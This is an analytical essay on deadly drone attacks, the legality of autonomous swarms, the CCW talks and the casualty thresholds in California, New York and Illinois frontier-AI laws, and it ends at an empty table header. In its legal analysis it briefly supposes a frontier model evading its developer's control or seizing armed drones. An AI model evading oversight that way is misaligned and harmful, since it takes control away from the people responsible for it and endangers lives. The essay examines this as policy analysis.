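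The reported death toll at Kalogi rose as more organisations counted. The local official reported 79 deaths the next day. *Intensifying hostilities in Kordofan* (2025), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), later reported at least 89 civilian deaths, 43 of them children. The head of the World Health Organization put the total at 114, including 63 children, according to UN News' *UN chief condemns deadly strikes on children’s nursery, hospital* (2025). For Tudun Biri, the lower figure of 85 comes from Human Rights Watch's *Nigeria Airstrike Victims Need Justice* (2024) and the higher one from Amnesty International.

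Sources disagree about how many people died at Nyala and who they were. Emergency Lawyers, a Sudanese rights group, reported more than 100 dead and 113 wounded, many of them women and children. *Strike on Darfur market killed civilians selling food to fighters, witnesses say* (Abdalla and Khaled, 2026) cites a witness who said that many of the dead were fighters and about 14 were civilians. The fighters belonged to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army since April 2023. A spokesman for a force allied with the army claimed that more than 150 "militia recruits" had died at a camp west of the city. Doctors Without Borders, which supports the hospital that treated the victims, counted at least 36 dead and more than 150 injured, according to allAfrica's *Au moins 36 morts et 150 blessés dans une nouvelle frappe* (2026). The Sudan Doctors Network counted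 21 dead and thought the cause was shelling.

Four of these six attacks killed more than 50 people even by the lowest counts, and all six did by the highest. None killed close to a thousand. The deadliest killed about as many people as the lorry attack in Nice (86), or somewhat more.

Injuries can also decide whether an attack reaches a threshold. *Ukrainian drone strike kills 13 inside Russia, authorities say* (Ronald and Vlasova, 2026) reports that an August 2026 strike on Nizhnekamsk, in Russia's Tatarstan region, killed at least 13 people and injured 75. It was the deadliest attack on Russia in more than two years, but 13 deaths are far below the threshold of 50. The state laws also count serious injuries, and by that measure the casualties would exceed 50 if at least 38 of the 75 injured were seriously hurt.

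People chose the target in all six cases where the choice is known. The Nigerian army said its personnel had seen a group of people from the air and "wrongly analyzed and misinterpreted their pattern of activities", according to HumAngle's *‘They Followed Wrong Intel’* (2023). The Sudanese officer who acknowledged the Amiet strike said the army was aiming at tankers it believed were taking fuel to the RSF. The spokesman called the Nyala attack "precise and targeted". The attacker in the Homs case is unknown, so there is no way to tell how the drones found their target, but a drone does not need to be able to search for people to hit a ceremony at a fixed place and time.

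### Tolls for whole wars

Sudan has the clearest death toll for a whole campaign. The UN Human Rights Office confirmed at least 2,230 civilian deaths there between January and October 2026, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). It attributed more than 1,630 of them, or 73 percent, to drones. In the first half of the year, drones accounted for more than 80 percent of 1,390 deaths, according to allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026). The two reports imply that the share fell to about 60 percent from July to October. That figure may change, since investigators often confirm deaths months after an attack.

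The weekly death toll also varied widely. The UN office documented at least 306 deaths from drone strikes in the first three weeks of October, according to allAfrica's *'Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks'* (2026). That is about 100 a week, compared with an average of fewer than 40 civilian deaths a week from drones over the ten months. The strikes hit homes, markets, hospitals, power stations and camps for displaced people, and the UN attributed them to both sides.

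In Ukraine, the UN's human rights monitors counted about 2,500 civilian deaths in 2025. They attributed 577 to short-range drones, more than twice as many as in 2024. Another 682 people died in attacks with long-range weapons, a category that includes both missiles and drones. Even if drones had caused all 682, drones of both kinds would account for only about half of the civilians killed that year.

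In Haiti, a government task force uses small armed drones against gangs that control most of the capital. Human Rights Watch counted more than 1,200 deaths in about 140 operations between March 2025 and January 2026, or roughly nine per operation. At least 60 of the dead apparently did not belong to any gang. The total is close to the number of civilians killed by drones in Sudan, but most of the dead in Haiti were alleged gang members.

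The best-known statistic about drones, that they cause 70 to 80 percent of casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, comes from estimates by soldiers and officials. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* gives it as an upper figure and credits it only to "commanders". A member of Ukraine's parliament told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Neither army publishes a full record of which weapon caused each of its casualties. The estimates may also overstate drones' share, because drones, unlike shells, often film their own attacks.

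The figure may still be roughly right, but it covers soldiers at the front and combines the wounded with the dead. Most of the drones that caused these casualties also had a pilot each. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how many civilians a group of drones could kill in one attack.

Drone attacks have become far more common. Vision of Humanity, a website run by the think tank Institute for Economics and Peace, reports 364 drone strike events worldwide in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025. About four in five events since 2018 were part of the war between Russia and Ukraine. An event can involve one drone or many. In 2025, Russia alone launched more long-range drones at Ukraine than there were strike events worldwide.

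### Deaths per drone launched at Ukraine

Ukraine's air force counted about 54,000 long-range drones launched by Russia in 2025. If drones had caused all 682 civilian deaths that the UN attributed to long-range weapons, the average would be:

682 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 0.013

That is 1.3 deaths for every 100 drones. The UN also counted about 4,400 injuries, which brings the total to between nine and ten casualties per 100 drones.

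The result could change a good deal depending on how many of the 682 deaths missiles caused and how many of the drones were decoys. Missiles caused many of the deaths. In November 2025, an attack on the city of Ternopil killed more than 30 people, most of them in buildings hit by cruise missiles. Russia also sends many decoys, cheap drones with little or no explosive, to distract the defenders. The table shows the average if missiles caused half of the deaths, and if 40 percent of the drones were decoys. Both percentages are assumptions.

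| | Deaths per 100 drones launched | Deaths per 100 drones, without decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Drones caused all 682 deaths | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Drones caused half of them | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Other errors are harder to quantify. The UN counts only deaths it can verify, so the real total is probably higher. It also leaves out soldiers, who were the targets of some strikes. The launch count comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war, but Ukraine would find it harder to inflate the number of drones launched than the number it shot down, because people on the ground and independent trackers follow the same attacks.

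The average, whatever its exact value, comes from attacks in which Russia aimed many of the drones at power stations, airfields and factories, often at night. Ukraine shot down or jammed most of them, and air-raid warnings gave people time to reach a shelter. An attack on an unprotected crowd could therefore kill many more people per drone. At Kalogi and Tudun Biri, for example, very few strikes killed at least 79 and 85 people, respectively.

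The average could also be too high. Russia's long-range drones are much larger than the hand-sized machines in *Slaughterbots* and carry far more explosive. A few disasters can account for a large share of the deaths. 6abc's *Russian strike on Ukrainian warehouse kills 37* (2026) reported that the strike on Myla killed 37 people because the drone hit a warehouse where, according to Ukrainian officials, shells and mines were stored. Similarly, burning fuel spread the fire at Amiet market. Those deaths depended on what was stored nearby as much as on the drone. People in a crowd run after the first explosion, so fewer of them may be in one place when later drones arrive.

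The six deadliest attacks don't give a better average either, because they were chosen for their high death tolls. Attacks on crowds that failed or killed two or three people rarely make international news. A fair average would require a count of all the drones that attackers have aimed at crowds, and nobody has one.

### More drones, and drones without pilots

The deadliest incidents on record involved few drones. At Kalogi, according to the local official, a single drone carried out the attack with three missiles. The UN inquiry into the Homs attack found evidence of at least two explosions. At Amiet, local authorities accused the army of launching 22 munitions, while a witness heard five large explosions. Most of these weapons were probably closer to small military aircraft than to the cheap quadcopters in the scaling argument, and a piloted aeroplane with the same bombs could have done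 as much harm.

Deaths from large numbers of drones have so far accumulated over months and years and across many places. Although Russia routinely sends hundreds of drones at Ukraine in one night, the deadliest attack of that war in the first eight months of 2026 was the single-drone strike at Myla. This is weak evidence against the scaling argument, because Russia spreads its drones over many cities and aims many of them at buildings. Nobody is known to have sent thousands of drones against people in one place, so the death tolls in Sudan and Ukraine cannot show whether such an attack would kill thousands.

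Almost no reported deaths are attributed to autonomous swarms. The unconfirmed test near Bakhmut would add at most two Russian soldiers, if it counts as a swarm. Vision of Humanity mentions a second possible case, from May 2025. Seven Russian V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission, circled together and coordinated attacks on vehicles and civilians. V2U drones can identify targets without a link to an operator, so this would be an armed fully autonomous swarm in Kallenborn's sense. But the account gives no death toll and does not explain how anyone could tell that the drones had abandoned their instructions rather than followed them.

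There are no confirmed deaths from autonomous swarms. But hardly anyone has used such a swarm, so the lack of confirmed deaths is weak evidence that they are harmless.

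## Whether autonomous swarms are indiscriminate

Kallenborn argues that autonomous swarms should be classed as weapons of mass destruction, partly because, he claims, their software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Ten drones could have this fault as easily as ten thousand, so this part of his argument does not depend on an attack causing mass casualties. It does depend on what the software can do, which may have changed since he wrote in 2020.

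### What the law requires

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and may attack only military targets. They may not use a weapon that they cannot aim at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot contain. They also may not attack a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack that breaks any of these limits is indiscriminate. Deliberately shooting a civilian is a separate breach, even if the attacker is very good at telling civilians from combatants. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering.

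Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons seem to breach these rules by nature, because attackers cannot contain the effects. Kallenborn adds that gas and germs work better against cities than against troops, who may have masks and vaccines, which gives attackers a reason to target civilians. By his figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed about 20,000 soldiers and roughly four to six times as many civilians.

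Whether even chemical or nuclear weapons are indiscriminate depends largely on where an attacker uses them. Gas killed mostly soldiers in the First World War because armies released it over trenches. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. Few weapons are indiscriminate "by nature" if that means indiscriminate in every possible use.

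### Rifles, rakes and farmers

An autonomous weapon must be able to recognise objects before it can attack lawfully. Kallenborn gives the example of a person carrying something long, which could be a rifle or a rake. Telling them apart depends on the quality of the image, and rain, snow or shadow can hide the necessary detail.

The weapon must then account for context. A man with a rifle may be a farmer, a guerrilla may look like a farmer, and a uniformed soldier may be too badly hurt to fight. Kallenborn thought it would be extremely hard to program a machine for every such case. He also noted that developers have to build this ability deliberately, and that some states might leave it out because careful judgement slows a weapon down.

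Militaries can avoid much of the risk of indiscriminate harm by choosing where to use autonomous weapons. Sea mines and Patriot air-defence batteries already work with some autonomy in places where accidental harm to civilians is unlikely. South Korea's gun turret stands in a demilitarised zone, where its operators can assume that anyone approaching is hostile. Warships are easier to recognise than soldiers, and the open sea has few places to hide. But Kallenborn worries that a drone might follow a target into a village or fly there by mistake.

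This last step is weaker than the rest. A drone has limited range, and its commander can confine it to an area, although this may fail. Cruise missiles also go astray over towns, but they are not generally considered indiscriminate by nature. Mobility makes mistakes more likely and harder to contain, but a swarm sent against ships far out at sea would endanger few civilians.

A software fault could matter more in a swarm than in a single drone. Viveros Álvarez, in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, imagines one drone that mistakes a school bus for a target and passes the error on, so that the others attack school buses too. She thinks such unpredictability would keep any swarm from passing the legal review that Protocol I requires for new weapons. But she gives no evidence of how often errors would spread this way, and drones that compare sensor data might also correct one another's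 errors.

### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines could eventually distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do. The table gives his six reasons, as summarised by Kallenborn, and Kallenborn's reply to each.

| Arkin's reason | Kallenborn's reply |
|---|---|
| A robot is expendable, so it can wait longer before firing | Robots are valuable, so armies will not want to lose them either |
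| It may have better sensors than a person | None |
| Fear and anger do not cloud its judgement | This matters only once its judgement is nearly human |
| It is less likely to see what it expects to see | The same |
| It can combine more information, faster | None |
| It can report crimes by the soldiers it works with | This does not apply to a weapon working alone |

Kallenborn's reply about cost applies to a large aircraft but not to a $1,000 drone that destroys itself when it attacks. Such a drone has no reason to fire in self-defence, which supports Arkin's view. But the drone is wasted if its battery runs out before it finds a soldier, and a commander who wants to avoid that may set it to attack on weaker evidence.

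Arkin's strongest point is that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who make terrible mistakes. The Nigerian army's strikes on the religious gathering at Tudun Biri were one such mistake, and a machine would not have to be perfect to do better. But it would have to recognize a religious gathering, which takes the kind of contextual understanding Kallenborn thinks machines lack.

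Precise drones can spare bystanders, but only if the attacker wants to spare them. A small charge that explodes beside one person endangers fewer people than an artillery shell, and a pilot with a camera can break off an attack if a child appears. Russian pilots around Kherson used the same precision to pursue civilians. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had used short-range drones to attack civilians there, and that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity.

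### What the software can do now

In 2012 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Kallenborn quotes, thought that machines might manage limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years. Progress has been much faster, and drones that can recognise some kinds of target are already flying in Ukraine. This progress has undermined Kallenborn's doubts about object recognition more than his doubts about context.

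Most public figures don't measure whether drones distinguish civilians from combatants. CSIS's 2025 study of Ukraine reported that software that keeps a drone on its target raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That share measures how often drones hit what a pilot has marked, regardless of whether the target is a civilian.

One of the few public error rates for identifying people comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found about 90 percent of its choices correct. The army denied using AI to identify militants. As described, Lavender worked from surveillance data, and people ordered the strikes, so its error rate is weak evidence of how well a drone could identify militants by camera.

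Even with a low error rate, most victims can be civilians if few soldiers are present. Suppose software correctly classifies 95 percent of soldiers and 95 percent of civilians, and drones attack everyone it classifies as a soldier. The table shows the result for 10,000 people in two hypothetical places.

| Place | Soldiers present | Civilians present | Soldiers attacked | Civilians attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
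| Front line | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8,550 | 50 |
| Town | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 495 |

At the front, fewer than one in a hundred of the people attacked would be civilians, compared with about five in six in the town. Even at 99 percent accuracy, the drones in the town would attack 99 civilians and 99 soldiers. The same software could therefore be acceptable in one place and indiscriminate in another, which supports Kallenborn's emphasis on keeping such weapons away from civilians.

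Armies have mostly stayed on the safer side of this line. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. It warns that swarms and AI targeting could erode these limits. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. This is a legal organisation's judgement, not a measurement, but it agrees with the one Kallenborn made six years earlier.

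Objects can also be hard to classify as military or civilian. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service. Even if a weapon recognised the bus correctly, striking it after that could be a crime, because it would no longer be a military target.

### A weapon that selects too well

The film *Slaughterbots* frightened people because its drones kill the particular people someone has chosen. If people are right to fear drones that pick their victims so accurately, it seems odd to condemn the same drones as indiscriminate.

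Both fears could come true, because they concern different abilities. Matching a face to a photograph is a narrow task, while deciding whether a stranger is a combatant requires understanding what the person is doing and why. A drone could be good at matching faces and still be hopeless at identifying combatants. Kallenborn makes room for this when he says that current technology cannot discriminate "except for specific pre-defined targets". The people on a list of faces are pre-defined targets, so the film's drones fall under his exception, at least when they target named people.

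A large attack could target civilians deliberately and also hit others by mistake. If drones searched a city of a million people for 1,000 dissidents and wrongly matched one face in every thousand, they would select about 1,000 other people too.

But the two fears cannot both support classing the weapon as indiscriminate. Better software would take these drones out of Kallenborn's category, but it would also make them more useful to a secret police. Viveros Álvarez's argument has the same problem. She says swarms carry out their objectives with "high-precision", then argues that large ones are inherently indiscriminate. She also says that using them would amount to crimes against humanity, but that charge requires an attack directed against civilians, and a weapon's inaccuracy does not prove that an attack was directed against them.

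A definition based on how many people one attacker can kill, such as Aguirre's, could cover both dangers. How the drones chose their victims would not matter, so Kallenborn's argument about discrimination would be unnecessary.

### Two orders

If a commander sends a swarm into a city with orders to attack anyone it finds, the attack is plainly unlawful, even though the software has not failed. The software may be able to distinguish soldiers from children, but the order doesn't require it to. The same order can have very different results elsewhere. By a developer's account, the ten drones near Bakhmut had such an order, but the only reported deaths were two soldiers. Such an order is still unlawful if it gives soldiers no chance to surrender, however few civilians are nearby.

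A commander could order a swarm to kill only members of one ethnic group. The swarm would then discriminate, but by a criterion that the law forbids. If the commander intended to destroy the group, in whole or in part, the crime would be genocide. The killers in Rwanda also selected their victims, often by checking identity cards, and this did not make the killing less grave.

Kallenborn's test of morality gives the wrong answer here because it classifies the swarm by its errors, although the order to target people by ethnicity is what makes the attack monstrous. The swarm would count as a discriminating weapon if the software sorted people accurately, but if it made many mistakes, because a camera cannot reliably establish ethnicity, it would count as indiscriminate and move closer to being a weapon of mass destruction.

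Both orders show that the worst uses of a swarm depend on the person in command. Kallenborn's argument applies to a different case, in which an army tries to attack only soldiers and its drones kill civilians by mistake. That is a serious danger in war, but it is not the mass killing that Russell warned about.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. The talks have centred on a two-part proposal to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing law and regulate the others (Le Poidevin 2026, Reuters). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has done the drafting.

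The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, prohibits using autonomous weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances. A separate clause forbids attacks on civilians, so an order to kill an ethnic group would be illegal even if the software made no mistakes. The draft does not mention swarms or weapons of mass destruction.

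The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons would probably not cover most swarms, because a state could point to a lawful use, such as an attack on warships. The draft's rules for the remaining weapons would therefore matter more. Under these rules, states should keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control", be able to switch the weapons off, and limit the area, duration and number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. A strict limit on the number of attacks would be directly relevant to Russell's worry about scale, but the draft sets no figure and uses only the word "should" for these measures.

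The ICRC wanted to go further and ban any autonomous weapon that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents a person. This would avoid the dispute about discrimination, because the ban would cover a swarm that attacks everyone, one that selects targets by their faces, and one that mistakes farmers for soldiers. The July draft of the group's report did not include such a ban. It had also dropped an earlier provision that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

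The experts adopted their report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report understated the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Political support looked strong, with 163 countries voting for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). A draft mandate released that month provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years.

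The decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November and ran over into the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons.

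Russia has a point about the two orders, since existing law forbids both. But the law is much less clear about how reliable a machine must be before an army may let it choose human targets, and it sets no limit on how many such machines a state may own.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold's account appears in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the result. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it is binding.

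The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also saw it as an achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to act outside the convention. States banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, but neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty.

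## The casualty thresholds in US state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic AI risk in the same words, with a low threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. But these casualties count only if a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, has done one of a few listed things. At least four drone attacks since October 2023 have each killed more than 50 people, and another attack of that size could easily fall outside all three laws.

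California wrote the definition first, in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first US safety law for frontier AI, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

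AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the full wording. The definition of catastrophic risk starts from a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer has to consider in advance what attacks its model might contribute to. The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material", or set a minimum probability.

The risk must be that a frontier developer will "materially contribute" to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying its frontier model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. "Storage" presumably covers models that thieves copy from a company's servers. Contributing requires less than causing, so a model can contribute to an attack that a terrorist planned, paid for and launched. The statute does not define how much help is material.

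To qualify, a model must be trained with a large amount of computing and must also be a "foundation model", meaning its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output, and made it adaptable to many tasks. Computing is measured by a count of operations, which includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

The casualty threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", which is far lower than OpenAI's own threshold. It is most naturally read as counting deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The statute does not define a serious injury, and the definition could decide many cases because drone attacks often injure more people than they kill. The statute refers only to "people", so soldiers count as well as civilians, wherever they are.

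More than $1 billion in property damage meets the threshold even if there are no casualties. Intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

The harm must arise "from a single incident", another term the statute does not define. There is no comma between "property" and "arising from a single incident", and under a common rule of interpretation such a phrase modifies only the words just before it. On that reading, only property damage would have to come from a single incident, and deaths could add up over many attacks. But the list of conduct is part of the same phrase, so the deaths would not have to involve any listed conduct either, and it is hard to believe that the legislature meant its careful list to apply only to property. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine adds the missing comma when it summarises the definition in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI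 Safety Law* (2026).

### The listed conduct

The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

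The list therefore covers help with a weapon only if it is a CBRN weapon. Equally expert help from a model with a bomb, a rifle or a drone would not be listed conduct, however many people died.

With conventional weapons, the model has to do the harm itself. The comparison with a human avoids the problem that software cannot commit a crime, but it leaves unclear what state of mind is required. Murder in California is an unlawful killing with "malice aforethought", which can be either an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for life. The statute does not specify whether the model itself must have something like malice or whether to imagine a person who did the same things on purpose. This matters if a model kills people by mistake, because a merely careless killing is usually manslaughter, which is not on the list. Assault is on the list, but it also requires a deliberate act.

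Arson and vandalism are also missing. Suppose a frontier model, acting without supervision, sent armed drones to burn down an empty refinery and did $2 billion of damage. That is twice the threshold, but the attack would not be murder, assault, extortion or theft, and hardly anyone would call it a cyberattack. It would count only if the model had evaded control. The property threshold therefore covers physical attacks much less fully than digital ones.

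Evading control counts whether or not it involves a crime. If a model took over a group of armed drones against the wishes of the people in charge, the takeover would be listed conduct, and 51 casualties would meet the rest of the definition. A model that obeys a terrorist is not evading its user's control. Even if it does something its developer tried to prevent, for instance because the terrorist has removed its safeguards, the terrorist, not the model, has evaded the developer's control.

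The legislature's findings, which come before the definition, help explain the list. They give three examples of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They do not mention drones or any other conventional weapon.

### Three exclusions

The definition excludes some risks that otherwise meet its conditions. One exclusion covers information that a model gives out if the public can find it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives out the same information. The exclusion could matter a good deal for drones, because hobbyists and universities have published a lot of flight software, but it covers only information and not actions a model takes.

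Another exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". It does not mention state governments, police forces or allied countries.

The last exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" without contributing materially to the harm. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it does protect a developer whose model is part of a larger system, such as a model that translates an operator's messages while other software flies the drones.

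### What developers have to do

The definition determines which dangers developers must plan for and report on, but it does not ban anything. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

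All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that kills or physically injures even one person. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish employees responsible for safety who warn the authorities about it. A large developer that fails to publish required documents, report incidents or follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

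SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. A company could probably legally ignore, in its framework, the possibility that its model would help someone build a conventional drone swarm, but it could be in breach if it ignored a foreseeable and material risk that the model would direct the swarm by itself.

Few of these terms are due for regular review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature did not ask it to review "catastrophic risk", so the review could widen the range of models the law covers but not add to developers' duties.

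### SB 1047's wider definition

An earlier California bill would have covered more kinds of drone attack. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Newsom vetoed it exactly a year before he signed SB 53. It concerned "critical harm" that a model had "caused or materially enabled", and it listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions
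- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did what would be a serious crime for a human
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity"

The bill gave no number for mass casualties. Its clause on crimes was wider than SB 53's in three ways. It applied when supervision was limited, while SB 53's applies only when there is no meaningful supervision. It covered any crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which would have included arson and some kinds of manslaughter. It also covered aiding and abetting such a crime.

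The clause on other grave harms would have mattered most for drones. If a model had materially enabled a swarm to kill several hundred people, a prosecutor could easily have argued that this was as severe as the listed harms, whatever the drones carried and whoever chose the targets. But the clause would also have left developers unsure which dangers they had to guard against. SB 1047 would also have required much more of developers, including that they be able to shut their models down and not release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

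In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous, but he did not object to the clause on other harms. SB 53 still kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

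### New York's change of threshold

New York initially set a higher threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions. The original version defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from CBRN weapons or from a model's autonomous conduct.

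Hochul signed the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's law now uses California's definition, with the same list of conduct and exclusions. The table shows what changed between the three versions.

| Law | Casualties | Damage | Must come from a single incident | Covers other harms of similar gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
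| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, for some causes | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | No |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | No |

The amendment almost halved the casualty threshold but weakened the law in most other respects. The original RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an outside audit every year. Cooley reports that lawmakers removed both provisions and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. New York still requires faster reporting than California. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred.

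The single-incident requirement also narrows the law. Five attacks that each killed 20 people would together have reached the original threshold if the same model's conduct was behind all of them. Under the amended text, each attack counts separately and would not reach the threshold unless it also seriously injured enough people.

### Illinois and Congress

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act repeats California's threshold, listed conduct and exclusions, and also requires the annual outside audit that New York had dropped. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish their frameworks or hire auditors until 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report from the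 American Enterprise Institute, discusses the same three states. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers their common template a national standard in practice, because developers of frontier models will operate in all three.

Congress could replace that template. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July the two members and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

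The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures as the state laws. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarizes the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. The summary does not specify which causes count, so it is unclear from it whether a swarm with conventional explosives would qualify. The answer would have greater consequences than under the state laws, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies above a higher size threshold would need continuing assessments by licensed outside verifiers.

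According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would leave states their powers to protect consumers and minors. That would remove most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, senators were negotiating a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

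Congress has passed none of these proposals. The White House has urged lawmakers to override state AI laws, but the law firm Cooley advised companies in the spring that the state laws remain in effect until Congress or the courts act. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Seven drone attacks under the California text

The table applies SB 53's definition to seven hypothetical attacks. Each causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, except the last, which is a series of attacks that kill 20 people each. In the last three cases, a frontier model directs the drones without supervision, because without that detail alone they would usually not meet the definition. The results are interpretations of the text, not court rulings.

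| Case | Within the definition? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
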